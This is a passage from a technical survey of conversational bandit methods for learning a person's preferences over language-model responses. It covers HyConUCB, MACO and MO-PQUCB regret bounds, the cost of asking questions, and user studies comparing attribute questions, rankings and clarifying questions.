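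Liu and colleagues proved that regret is at least of order √(dT) when the pool of responses changes over time. They also showed that if the possible responses fill a cube in the feature space, regret is at least of order d√T, even if the learner asks a question in every round.

Questions can therefore lower the constant in the regret bound, replace some computation, as in MACO, or cover directions that the response pool doesn't. But they don't improve the worst-case regret rate when the number of questions per round is limited.

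### HyConUCB: rate the responses, compare the attributes

*Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* introduced HyConUCB in October 2026, with the clearest regret bound that includes the benefit of questions. HyConUCB learns from ratings or likes of single items and from answers to comparative questions about key-terms, such as "Do you prefer comedies or horror movies?" RelativeConUCB combined these two kinds of feedback earlier, but without a regret bound.

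The experiments use logistic models for both kinds of feedback. A person likes a response with probability σ(x·θ*), and key-term comparisons follow the same formula as in ConDuel. In the running example, the person likes B 73% of the time and D 50% of the time. Regret is now the difference between these probabilities, so showing D instead of B adds 0.23 to the regret.

In each round, HyConUCB does the following:

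1. If the schedule allows a question, it scores every pair of key-terms by the uncertainty about their difference in value and divides by the highest score.
2. It chooses probabilities for the pairs that make the average score high but also cover every direction the questions can reach. Then it draws one pair at random.
3. It fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood to all the ratings and comparisons.
4. It shows the response with the highest upper-confidence-bound score.

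If p(q) is the probability of asking about a pair whose vectors differ by q, and s(q) is that pair's score, the second step maximises

Σ p(q) s(q) + ξ log λ_min(Σ p(q) q qᵀ).

λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that questions can reach. In the experiments, ξ is 0.05, so the average score is at least 95% of the highest score, but the proof guarantees only about 5% of the best possible coverage.

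### What the reduction factor can and cannot do

In the bound for HyConUCB, the reduction factor is

1/√(1 + η/v̄), with η = gρr/4.

The number g is a guaranteed amount of information that each question adds in every direction it can reach, ρ is the number of questions per round, and r is the number of dimensions that the questions span. The number v̄ is the largest slope of the logistic function at any available response's value. It measures how informative a rating can be. (The remaining symbol in the table, s̄, is the average slope at the best response.)

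The factor comes from the determinant argument for LinUCB. Questions also increase the determinant of V, so the showings account for a smaller share of its growth. Earlier proofs for ConLinUCB and ConDuel dropped one of these two sources at this step, so they couldn't show that having both helps.

With logistic answers, the possible reduction is small. The slope is never more than ¼, and two key-terms' vectors differ by a length of at most 2. One comparison therefore adds at most ¼ × 2² = 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues. Spread over r dimensions, that is at most 1/r each, so η is at most ρ/4. A response that the person likes half the time, such as D, makes v̄ = ¼. The factor is then at least

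1/√(1 + ρ),

the same expression as in the lower bound. It is 0.71 for one question per round and 0.91 for one every five rounds.

The algorithm's actual guarantee is even weaker. With 5% coverage, the factor for one question every five rounds is 0.995, a reduction of less than half a percent. The guarantee also doesn't cover an initial warm-up period. Under the synthetic test's settings, the proof's formula gives a warm-up of more than 190,000 rounds, but the test lasted 5,000.

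Directions that the questions miss don't benefit at all. If the comparisons span r of the d dimensions, the leading term falls by the factor

√((d − r + r/(1 + η/v̄)) / d).

Comparisons among 13 style words span at most 12 dimensions, so with 64 features, even unlimited questions with perfectly informative answers would lower the regret bound by only 10%. In the running example, comparing "short" with "funny" measures a component of the preference vector with length 0.36 and misses a perpendicular component with length 0.93.

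The factor can be much smaller if the person likes nearly everything. Ratings then contain little information because the person almost always says yes, but comparisons between key-terms remain just as informative. The paper constructs such a case by adding the same amount to every response's value. When that amount is 6 and the values lie between 5 and 7, v̄ is only 0.007. In simulation, HyConUCB had the lowest regret in this case, and rating one key-term at a time hardly improved on asking no questions. But the person likes even the worst response 99.3% of the time, so making the worst possible choice in each of 5,000 rounds would lose only 29 likes.

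### Measured savings

On ordinary synthetic data, HyConUCB's regret was over 40% lower than that of OFUGLB-UCB, a similar algorithm that learns only from ratings. The test had ten features, 100 simulated users and 100 random responses per round. HyConUCB asked ten questions every 50 rounds, or 1,000 in total.

The reduction is much larger than the 9% from the bound, but the two results are consistent. The bound limits regret for the hardest possible combination of a person's taste and the pool of responses, and the ratio of two upper bounds needn't match the ratio of the actual regrets.

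The length of the preference vectors, which was 4, 6 or 8, probably explains part of the gap. At length 8, the best of 100 random responses has a value of about 5.6, so the person likes it 99.6% of the time. The slope there is 0.004, against a maximum of 0.25, so once the system shows good responses, it learns almost nothing more from the ratings. Key-terms are averages of many responses, so their values are closer together and the person's choice between two of them is less predictable. The bound doesn't reflect this advantage because v̄ is the largest slope in the pool, and some mediocre response that the system rarely shows keeps it near 0.25.

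Choosing the questions carefully mattered much less than asking them. At length 8, a version of HyConUCB that asked random questions did slightly better than the original. But on Yelp data, HyConUCB came first, ConDuel second and the random version fourth.

Random questions also did best in a test on LLM routing, where the system chooses which of four language models should answer each query. HyConUCB was close behind. The key-terms were four kinds of task, each linked to the model that performs best on it. Four key-terms form only six pairs, so a clever rule for choosing which pair to ask about can improve little on random choice.

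The researchers simulated the answers using a preference vector fitted to separate training data. As in Zhang and colleagues' test on Toutiao, the answers therefore summarised data that the algorithm without questions never received.

Even with that help, ConDuel had slightly more regret than the algorithm without questions. Its confidence region allows for the smallest slope that could occur anywhere, so the region becomes very wide when preference vectors are long. At length 8, this makes its bound almost 3,000 times as large as HyConUCB's. ConDuel therefore explores far more than it needs to, and the extra answers help it little.

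### What if questions have a cost?

All these results count the loss from every response the system shows, but they add no loss for asking questions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every algorithm ran for T rounds, and all except LinUCB also asked b(T) questions. Asking more questions therefore nearly always looks better. When Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule from ⌊log t⌋ to 10⌊log t⌋ questions, regret was lowest at 10⌊log t⌋. UserAlign's guarantee instead limits the number of comparisons the algorithm makes before it stops.

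The HyConUCB test shows why the bother of answering a question affects whether it is worth asking. Let ℓ be the average loss per showing without questions, so five showings lose 5ℓ. If one question every five rounds cuts regret by 40%, they lose 3ℓ, and the question saves 2ℓ. It is then worth asking only if it bothers the person less than the loss from two average showings. If regret is instead multiplied by the worst-case factor of 0.91, the question saves only 0.44ℓ.

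The first phase of MACO gives exact figures. In the earlier pool with 39 copies of A and one of C, MACO asked 78 questions and so reduced the showings of C from 82 to five. Each showing of C costs the person in the running example 0.2. Adding a cost per question to regret gives these totals per device:

| Cost per question | G-optimal design, no questions | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
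| 0.1 | 16.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| 0.3 | 16.4 | 24.4 |

MACO loses its advantage when answering a question burdens the user about as much as seeing C. It also collects 36 more ratings than the G-optimal design. If giving a rating takes as much effort as answering a question, the burden at which MACO breaks even falls to about 0.14.

How often the system asks questions also matters. Liu and colleagues note that in experiments with earlier conversational bandits, the number of questions grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, but the proofs need it to grow in proportion to T. If each question counts as a fixed amount of regret, the regret added by questions then also grows in proportion to T, while the regret they can prevent grows only as √T. For example, suppose there are ten features (d = 10), regret without questions is exactly √(dT), and the system asks one question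 every five rounds, each counted as 0.05 regret. If the answers reduce regret by 9%, that reduction outweighs the regret added by the questions for about 760 rounds. After that, the person would have been better off without them.

A logarithmic schedule, with 30 questions in 1,000 rounds, avoids this problem. If Dai and colleagues used that schedule for ConUCB on StyleEval, each question reduced their simulated users' regret by about 2.2, more than the largest possible loss from showing one response.

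## What questions reveal that one ranking does not

In many of the tests where questions lowered regret, the algorithm that asked them also received more answers than the algorithms it was compared with. A fairer comparison gives every method the same amount of the person's time, and the natural baseline is then to have the person rank responses once.

### What the ranking of four drafts leaves open

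Suppose the person ranks the four drafts of the dinner note B, A, C, D without error. Such a ranking gives information about the direction of θ* but not its length. The direction is an angle, with 0° for someone who cares only about brevity and 90° for someone who cares only about humour. The person in the running example is at 36.9°.

B ranks above A only if the humour weight is more than a third of the brevity weight, which puts the angle above 18.4°. A ranks above C only if the brevity weight is larger than the humour weight, which puts the angle below 45°. C's place above D doesn't narrow that range. B is the best of the four for every angle from 18.4° to 63.4°, so the system can safely send B.

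Now the model writes a fifth draft, E = (0.96, 0.28), which is almost as short as A and slightly funny. B is better than E only if the humour weight is more than half the brevity weight, which means an angle above 26.6°. The ranking is consistent with angles both above and below that. If these angles are all equally likely, B has a 69% chance of being better.

More comparisons among the original four drafts can't narrow the range. Their six pairs change order at 18.4°, 45°, 63.4° (two pairs), 81.9° and 108.4°, all outside it. Asking the person to choose between the key-terms "short" and "funny" doesn't help either, because that answer changes at 58°, which is also outside the range.

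Comparing B with E settles it if the person makes no mistakes. But the two drafts differ in value by only 0.064, so even with θ* ten times as long, the person would pick the better one only 65% of the time. The system can instead have the model write two drafts that differ in the same direction but by much more. One, at (−0.45, 0.89), is fairly long and very funny, and the other, at (0.45, −0.89), is fairly short and very serious. The preference between them also changes at 26.6°, but the same person would pick the better one 97% of the time.

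The system could also ask in words, "Does humour matter at least half as much to you as brevity?" But the person doesn't know how much humour the system counts as one unit, whereas a pair of drafts shows the amounts.

If the system only has to choose between B and E, the answer helps little, because with a θ* of length 1, sending B without asking loses at most 0.05. The answer helps more if it also guides later notes.

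### When an attribute question adds something

Suppose the system asks, "Which matters more to you, brevity or humour?" If each key-term is purely about its attribute, the two key-terms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same as A and C. Under the linear model, the question therefore reveals exactly what comparing A with C reveals, and the person answers "brevity" 55% of the time, just as often as they choose A over C. An error-free ranking already gives the system this answer.

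A yes-or-no question about an attribute can add information when no two drafts differ only in that attribute. Suppose the pool holds only A, C and a draft halfway between them, so that every gain in humour brings the same loss of brevity. People with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) would rank these drafts identically, although the second person dislikes humour. Asking "Do you like humorous notes?" would tell them apart. The answer can't change the order of those three drafts, but it matters once the model writes one that is both short and funny, such as B.

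The other case is a graded answer. If the person says brevity matters 8 out of 10 and humour 6 out of 10, the ratio gives the angle of 36.9° directly. Scoring A and C out of 10 would also give the angle, so the gain comes from the grades rather than from asking about attributes.

A system can also ask for the reason behind a choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two ways of driving a car and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. Their model assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference. When one draft is briefer and the other is funnier, the stated reason adds nothing if people answer without error, because someone who likes both qualities and prefers A to D must be giving more weight to A's brevity than to D's humour.

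A person's reason for choosing a draft is informative when that draft is better in both respects. Nearly everyone who likes brevity and humour will prefer a draft at (0.4, 0.8) to an average one, so the choice reveals little. But if someone says humour was the reason, then 0.8 times their humour weight exceeds 0.4 times their brevity weight. Their angle must therefore be above 26.6°, which means B beats E.

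In a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues also found that people compared options more accurately when they had to name a feature. The fitted consistency parameter rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which raises the chance of picking the better of two options that differ by 0.5 in value from 69% to 94%. This may be partly because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge. In the main study, people preferred the car trained with both comparisons and named features.

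### Counting the effort

Reading drafts and making decisions take effort, and how rankings compare with questions depends on which kind of effort we count. The table shows how closely each method locates the angle in the running example if the person makes no mistakes.

| Method | Drafts to read | Yes-or-no decisions | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank A, B, C and D | 4 | At least 5 | 18.4° to 45° |
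| Two comparisons of new drafts | 4 | 2 | 0° to 90° |
| Five comparisons of new drafts | 10 | 5 | 33.8° to 45° |
| Five questions about attributes | 0 | 5 | 33.8° to 45° |

The last three rows assume that each question cuts the remaining range in half. Five such questions reproduce the whole ranking and also show that B beats E. But for the same amount of reading, the ranking is much better than separate comparisons, because the person uses each draft in several comparisons.

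The attribute questions look best of all, but the fourth would have to be something like "Does brevity matter more than 2.4 times as much to you as humour?", which few people could answer reliably.

For 20 responses, a full ranking takes at least 62 yes-or-no comparisons in the worst case, while finding only the best takes 19 if the system doesn't use features of the responses. At least 43 of the comparisons in the full ranking therefore only sort responses the person won't use. These extra comparisons are worth making only if the system learns something from them that it can use for later prompts.

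A feature model can reduce the number of comparisons further. Suppose the 20 responses have two features and lie evenly spaced around a circle. Each response is best for an 18° range of preference directions, and five well-chosen comparisons find the range that contains the person's own. The saving disappears when there are many features.

The time per answer also varies with the type of question. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of robots that look for a particular object, 20 people took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.25 seconds to answer an open-ended one. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions. The questions were about an object the person had in mind, and may be easier to answer than questions about taste.

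*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) measured the time people needed to tell an assistive robot how to behave. Answering a questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. A third method required all 153 pairwise comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 before the 30-minute limit.

That is about 44 seconds per comparison, because they had to watch videos. Comparing every pair of 18 options takes 153 comparisons, but sorting them by binary search takes at most 59. Finding only the best takes 17, or about 12 minutes at that speed. So part of the burden came from asking about every pair.

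### Planning the questions in advance

Instead of asking for a single ranking, a system can plan several questions and ask them all at once, which for some purposes is as good as adapting to the answers. In linear regression, the uncertainty about a response, xᵀV⁻¹x, depends on which responses the person has rated but not on the ratings. The system can therefore plan all its questions beforehand if the goal is to estimate θ* well in every direction. With comparisons this is only approximately true, because the information in an answer also depends on how much the two responses differ in value.

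The plan does have to be good. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which only one of many lists contains an item with a certain feature. With L lists, d features and n questions, their bound on the squared error scales as dL/n when lists are chosen uniformly at random, and as d²/n under an optimal design. With 100 lists and three features, the second bound is about 33 times smaller. A system could therefore beat random questions through good planning alone, without adapting to the answers. UserAlign beat random pairs in its study with people, but the study had no group with a planned design, so it doesn't show whether adapting was necessary.

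Adapting questions to earlier answers helps more when the system only needs to find the best response. After a few answers, most of the pool is ruled out, and the useful questions are about the remaining responses. In the example with responses around a circle, a complete advance plan has to cover every boundary between neighbouring ranges, while an adaptive system covers only those near the person's angle. A compromise is to ask one batch of questions and use the answers to choose a second batch.

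| Responses around the circle | Adapting after every answer | Two batches | All in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 44 | 500 |

For 20 responses, pausing once to adapt provides most of the benefit. Mukherjee and colleagues note that combining an optimal design with elimination gives adaptive algorithms of this kind.

People may also like batches better. In a second study in *ProCompNav*, 14 of 20 people preferred batched questions to interleaved ones, and the median time per question was 5.28 seconds when batched and 6.27 when interleaved. An adaptive system has to eliminate enough questions to make up for the interruptions.

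### Ranking attributes instead of responses: MO-PQUCB

People often rank attributes without being asked, as when they request "a cheap and clean hotel". MO-PQUCB, the algorithm in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (June 2026), learns from such requests. Each hotel has an unknown average score for each attribute, such as cleanliness or location, and each person has an unknown weight for each attribute. The hotel's value to the person is the inner product of these scores and weights. A request names the person's top m attributes in order, and the algorithm assumes that this ranking follows a Plackett-Luce model in which each attribute's value is its weight.

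The paper proves that such requests are not enough by themselves. A Plackett-Luce ranking depends only on the differences between weights. Two people with weights of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.25, 0.05) for brevity and humour would both name brevity first 55% of the time, so no number of rankings could tell them apart. But the first person's favourite draft is B and the second's is A. An algorithm that learns preferences only from such rankings can therefore keep choosing wrongly forever, with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

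Reactions to responses supply the missing information. The first person would rate A 0.8, and the second would rate it 0.25. Comparing two responses can also help if their features have different totals. A's and C's features both total 1, so comparing them misses the same information as ranking brevity and humour. Comparing A with B avoids this problem because B's features total 1.4.

MO-PQUCB first estimates the weights from the requests alone, with their average set to zero. It then fits the full weights c to the person's overall ratings g of hotels with attribute scores r, and penalises any departure from the first estimate ĉ_req:

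ĉ = argmin α Σ (c·r − g)² + (1 − α)‖c − ĉ_req‖²,

where α sets how much the ratings count. This resembles ConUCB's estimate, except that the penalty is very weak in the one direction that the requests can't reveal, a change of all the weights by the same amount. The algorithm then picks the hotel with the highest estimated value plus two bonuses, one for uncertainty about the hotel's scores and one for uncertainty about the person's weights.

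The paper gives a regret bound of order √(T log T) per person, compared with √T log T for PRUCB, an earlier algorithm that learns only from ratings. At 20,000 rounds, the bounds differ by a factor of about three. However, the proof seems to contain the same mistake as ConUCB's. Its allowance for noise in the ratings shrinks in proportion to α, but the noise, measured in the distance the proof uses, shrinks only in proportion to √α. An allowance large enough to cover the noise would remove the improvement.

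Using the same weights for requests and ratings is also a strong assumption. Someone who rates hotels out of 100 instead of out of 5 has weights 20 times as large. According to the model, their requests should then be far more consistent, but changing the rating scale doesn't change how people ask for hotels.

In simulations, MO-PQUCB had lower regret than all seven competitors on synthetic data and on data from TripAdvisor and BeerAdvocate, a beer-review site. But it used far more user feedback than ConUCB. The TripAdvisor test had ten users, six attributes, 62 hotels and 20,000 rounds. By default, in each round the user ranked every attribute, so each simulated user ranked all six about 2,000 times. ConUCB asked like-or-dislike questions on a schedule of 5 log T, or about 50 in 20,000 rounds. On the synthetic data, which had 20 attributes, naming the top five or ten worked much better than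 naming only the first.

### Misleading and vague requests

The paper also examines requests that don't match what the person wants. In its model, a fraction ε of requests come from a scrambled version of the person's weights. Once half are scrambled, no method can reliably recover the weights from rankings alone. For lower fractions, a modified version, MO-PQUCB-GL, gives each request its own correction vector and penalises its length. This shrinks most corrections to zero, so the system can discount the few requests that don't fit the rest. With 20% of requests scrambled, this version still had the lowest regret.

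This protects against occasional errors, but not if the system misreads a word like "comfortable" in the same way every time.

In the test where one copy of a language model wrote the requests and another ranked the attributes, one simulated traveller cared about cleanliness, sleep quality, service, rooms, value and location, in that order. The first copy wrote a request for "excellent cleanliness, quiet environment, and great service". The second copy had to rank all six attributes, so it guessed the order of the last three and put location ahead of value. The Plackett-Luce model also works with partial rankings, so the system could have recorded only the three attributes the request mentioned.

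The researchers also made some requests deliberately vague, such as one for a hotel for a business trip. Regret rose only gradually as they added noise. But a request like that gives almost no information about how the person ranks the attributes, so a clarifying question would probably be more useful than a guess.

### Comparing groups of responses

A person can also compare two groups of drafts, for example all the short ones with all the funny ones. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a tool for this and tested it on videos of a simulated hopping robot. The tool arranges the videos in a tree of similar behaviours. The user picks two groups, or accepts a suggested pair, and marks the better one.

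Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this tool and ordinary pairwise comparison, for 21 minutes each. With groups they gave 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of their preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The robot trained on group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the one trained on pairs, and it did better in seven of the ten cases. With so few people, that could easily be chance, because if the two tools were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven times out of ten in about a third of such studies.

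The number of preferences also overstates how much information the tool gets. If the larger group has eight videos, the tool records eight preferences from one judgement, and a wrong judgement makes all eight wrong. In a simulation that limited every method to the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the system did worse than pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user did better than pairs, but the difference wasn't significant, and that user used the true rewards to choose them.

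The participants found the group tool more efficient but harder to use. They had 30 minutes of training, which would be far too much for someone choosing a dinner note.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested attribute questions against a ranking of the same LLM responses, with the same people or with equal time, but several have made similar comparisons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 36 people taught a system which mushrooms were tasty. One group compared pairs of mushrooms, a second also compared the mushrooms' features, and a third also described the important features in words. The system learned fastest from the third group.

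However, Peng and colleagues told the participants which preferences to express, so the study doesn't show whether people know their own. They also gave each group 30 questions instead of equal time. Only the second group took significantly longer than the first, although the third also had to write a description. Twelve people per group are probably too few to compare effort.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback on control tasks, with about 10,000 pieces of each. One kind, scores for clusters of similar situations, resembles answers about key-terms and was generally among the best. But in the main test each score was the cluster's exact average reward, which a person may not be able to judge as accurately.

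Chen and colleagues provide the closest evidence from real people and LLM responses, with both stated priorities and ratings from about six conversations per person. A model trained on everyone's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs in the right order. Adding a person's stated priorities didn't detectably improve accuracy, and neither did adding weights learned from their scores in other conversations. Using comments that asked for shorter or longer answers, or mentioned formatting, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of the average person. This suggests that a few minutes spent collecting either stated priorities or ratings may do little to help predict a person's choices on new topics, but the study didn't equalise the effort spent on each or choose the questions to be informative.

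A direct test could work as follows. Each participant asks for a short text, and a model writes a pool of 40 versions with known features. The participant then has 120 seconds, including reading time, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

| Group | Task | Likely amount in 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Order a list that an optimal design chose in advance | 6 drafts |
| Attributes | Answer questions about style, chosen by their uncertainty | 20 to 40 questions |
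| Comparisons | Choose between pairs that adapt to earlier answers | 4 pairs |

These amounts assume drafts of 57 words, the median length in the data of Chen and colleagues, and a reading speed of four words per second. The upper figure for attributes uses the response time from *ProCompNav*. All groups should start from the same model of the average person, so they differ only in the evidence they collect.

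The main outcome should be which draft participants prefer in a blind comparison between the system's pick and the average-person model's top-ranked draft. If a method wins only half the time, its questions did not improve the pick. Participants should also choose the response they prefer in each of ten pairs of responses to a new prompt, because the ranking of the four dinner notes was enough to choose among them and fell short only when E appeared.

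Satisfaction would be a poor outcome measure for the proposed test, because feeling understood might lead people who had answered questions to approve of a poor draft. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people received help with everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a hotel, and half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Those who answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. A blind choice avoids most of this problem. Repeating the choice a few days later would show whether questions about humour had only made people think about humour.

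The test would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win-rates of 80% and 88%, but UserAlign's study had 120.

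## Do people answer as the models assume?

A bandit algorithm models a person as a fixed list of weights plus random noise. Its guarantees hold only if the person's taste stays the same, the value of a response is linear in its features, the errors in different answers are independent, and answers about attributes agree with choices among responses. Simulated users usually meet these conditions by design. In the tests of ConUCB, ConLinUCB, CLiSK, MACO and HyConUCB, a formula generated every answer about a key-term, so evidence about real people must come from other studies.

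### Does taste stay fixed?

In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often changed their answers. The test can't show whether their preferences had changed or their answers were noisy. Collecting more answers reduces noise, but if preferences have changed, the system needs to discard old answers. Repeating some pairs after an hour and others after three days would help distinguish the two explanations, although people might remember what they chose an hour earlier.

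Preferences also depend on the request. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, the weight people gave to length averaged 5.6, but it was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. It also rose with the length of the prompt. Participants shared these shifts, so a system could learn them from everyone's data and adjust each person's weights to the type of request.

People also differed in stable ways, especially in how much they cared about length. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's weights well.

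### Is value linear in the features?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* partly tests whether people answer as the models assume. Its 87 participants chose between responses that used their personal details and responses that didn't. A linear model with 12 features, such as the number of headings and the relevance of the personal details, correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the pairs directly.

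No model could predict every clear preference, because people repeated only 73.9% of them three days later. A perfect model would predict about 85%, by the same calculation that gave 80% for all preferences. The linear model fell 12 points short of that, possibly because preferences are nonlinear, because features are missing, or because people differ and the model used the same weights for everyone.

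Chen and colleagues' better model of the average person was only slightly more accurate than their linear one. That suggests curvature matters little for the average person, but averaging can hide curvature in individual preferences. If one reader wants a little humour and another wants a lot, the average of their two curved preferences may be almost linear.

No study seems to have tested whether one person's taste in LLM responses is a linear function of the responses' embeddings. UserAlign assumes that it is and worked with real people, but nobody compared it with a nonlinear model.

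### Are the errors independent?

MACO may ask the same question 82 times and treat the error in each answer as independent of the others. No one has measured how strongly these errors are correlated in practice. There is better evidence about a different kind of dependence, between similar responses.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the random amounts are independent, but whatever makes a reader like one draft more today probably also makes them like a nearly identical draft more. The random amounts then largely cancel when the reader compares the two, so the better draft wins more often than the model predicts.

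Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They gave each language model one Bradley-Terry value and estimated a factor that multiplies the difference in value between related models. Relative to unrelated models, the factor was 1.37 for two versions of the same model and 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. If errors for unrelated models are independent, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the errors for two versions of the same model.

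Correlated noise is one explanation, but the votes come from many people and prompts, so differences in taste could be another. Two versions of a model may share a style that some voters love and others hate. Votes comparing either version with a third model would then split by taste, while votes comparing the two versions would depend on quality. Bakshi and colleagues can't separate these explanations with their data.

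If the effect also holds for one reader, it matters for candidate pools because a single model usually writes all the responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person with a θ* ten times as long picks B over the similar draft E 65% of the time. A factor of 1.37 raises that to 71%. A system that learned mainly from such pairs of similar drafts would overestimate how consistently the person chooses between very different ones.

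People also sometimes have no preference between two responses. In the Arena data, 44% of votes between two versions of a model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people steered a system that summarised news articles or adjusted photos. Those who had to rank the options without ties answered "I don't know" more often than those who could mark two options as equal. If UserAlign forces an indifferent person to choose, its shortcut may rule out half of the possible weights because of an arbitrary answer. Letting people choose a tie avoids this, and extensions of the Bradley-Terry model assign ties their own probability.

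### Do answers about attributes agree with choices?

The restaurant survey of 55 people suggested that people judge a category by its best examples. Chen and colleagues tested the link between attributes and choices on a much larger scale and found that the link depends on how one measures the attribute.

The researchers first measured attributes from the text of the responses, using vocabulary variety for creativity and the number of warnings for safety. People who said an attribute was important hardly rewarded it more. A one-standard-deviation increase in stated importance raised the weight on the attribute by 0.09 rating points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

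The researchers then measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. The figure rose to 0.93, and the effect disappeared when they paired each stated priority with the wrong attribute. People who said they valued creativity tended to prefer models that others found creative. The effect is still small compared with the 5.6 points for length.

This suggests that, for a conversational bandit, readers should decide which drafts get the key-term "creative". If software assigns it by counting unusual words, a person who answers a question about "creative" drafts may have a different quality in mind.

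Specific requests agreed better with ratings, but not perfectly. Chen and colleagues estimate that someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about −0.6 points. Someone who had asked in one of five would still give it about 4.3, so they would usually rate the longer response higher. These figures are rough because the software that searched the comments missed about four in five requests. Even so, a system shouldn't assume that a person who once asks for a shorter answer will always prefer the shorter draft.

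### Evidence that questions help

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model writes its own questions. Each of 388 people had five minutes to convey to GPT-4 what they wanted. Some answered its open-ended or yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples it made up. Others wrote a description of what they wanted or, in one of the three tasks, labelled real articles.

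GPT-4 then used this information to predict the person's judgements of new cases: which articles they would read, when they think stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which email addresses they would consider valid. Methods scored higher if they led to good predictions quickly.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report in the final version of their paper that open-ended questions did better than written descriptions for articles and emails, and about as well for the moral question. Open-ended questions also did better than labelling real articles. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and yes-or-no questions were among the easiest.

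These results support asking questions, but not the bandit algorithms that ask them, because GPT-4 read the whole conversation and had no preference vector. Each combination of task and method had only 20 to 30 people, and no participant chose among LLM responses.

The email task also showed how poorly people can describe what they want. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. On average, predictions from the written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though the difference could be due to chance.

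Newer studies also report benefits for little extra effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people taught a robot by answering ten preference questions, and it learned a better reward when the questions came with explanations. They reported less physical effort than people in another study who had guided a robot by hand, and there was no evidence of more mental effort. Ou and colleagues found that ranking a list of summaries took longer than comparing two, but the time per summary didn't differ detectably. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people rated the usefulness of two clarifying questions at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort.

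Other evidence comes only from simulated users. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to question role-played people, and its final responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to ask about broad tastes, such as film genres, before specific ones, such as directors. Its simulated user looked up each answer in a written profile and said "I don't know" if it wasn't there.

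Such a user never changes its mind or misremembers what it likes. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that simulated people could stand in for real ones on articles and emails, but not on the moral question.

### After questions, people check less

Zheng and colleagues studied what happens after the questions end. Each of their 180 participants worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner, and half of the participants answered two questions before each response.

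Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of taste. For example, in one part of the smart-lock scenario, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the person could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the matters of taste in two of the three parts.

Each person saw one correct response and two that followed their answers but broke a requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get one they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

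| Outcome | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flaw correctly named in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Flaw noticed, according to the person afterwards | 50% | 40% |

The differences in time and acceptance were statistically significant, but those in the last two rows were not. The study therefore doesn't show that questions made people worse at finding flaws, though it can't rule that out. The review times exclude the time people spent answering the questions.

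Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a response with a flaw in a part the questions covered, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. They also named the flaw less often when it was in a part the questions covered (23% of cases, compared with 37%). Among people who got no questions, 39% accepted a flawed response. This is close to the 43% for flaws the questions didn't cover, so most of the extra acceptance was of flaws in the parts they did cover.

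People who had answered questions felt less need to double-check the responses, although they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant. The questions may have made them feel that the parts they were asked about were settled, but the responses also suited them better. For a part it hadn't asked about, the assistant picked one of two options at random. If a person had a clear preference in every part, an average of 2.5 parts would match it after two questions and 1.5 without any.

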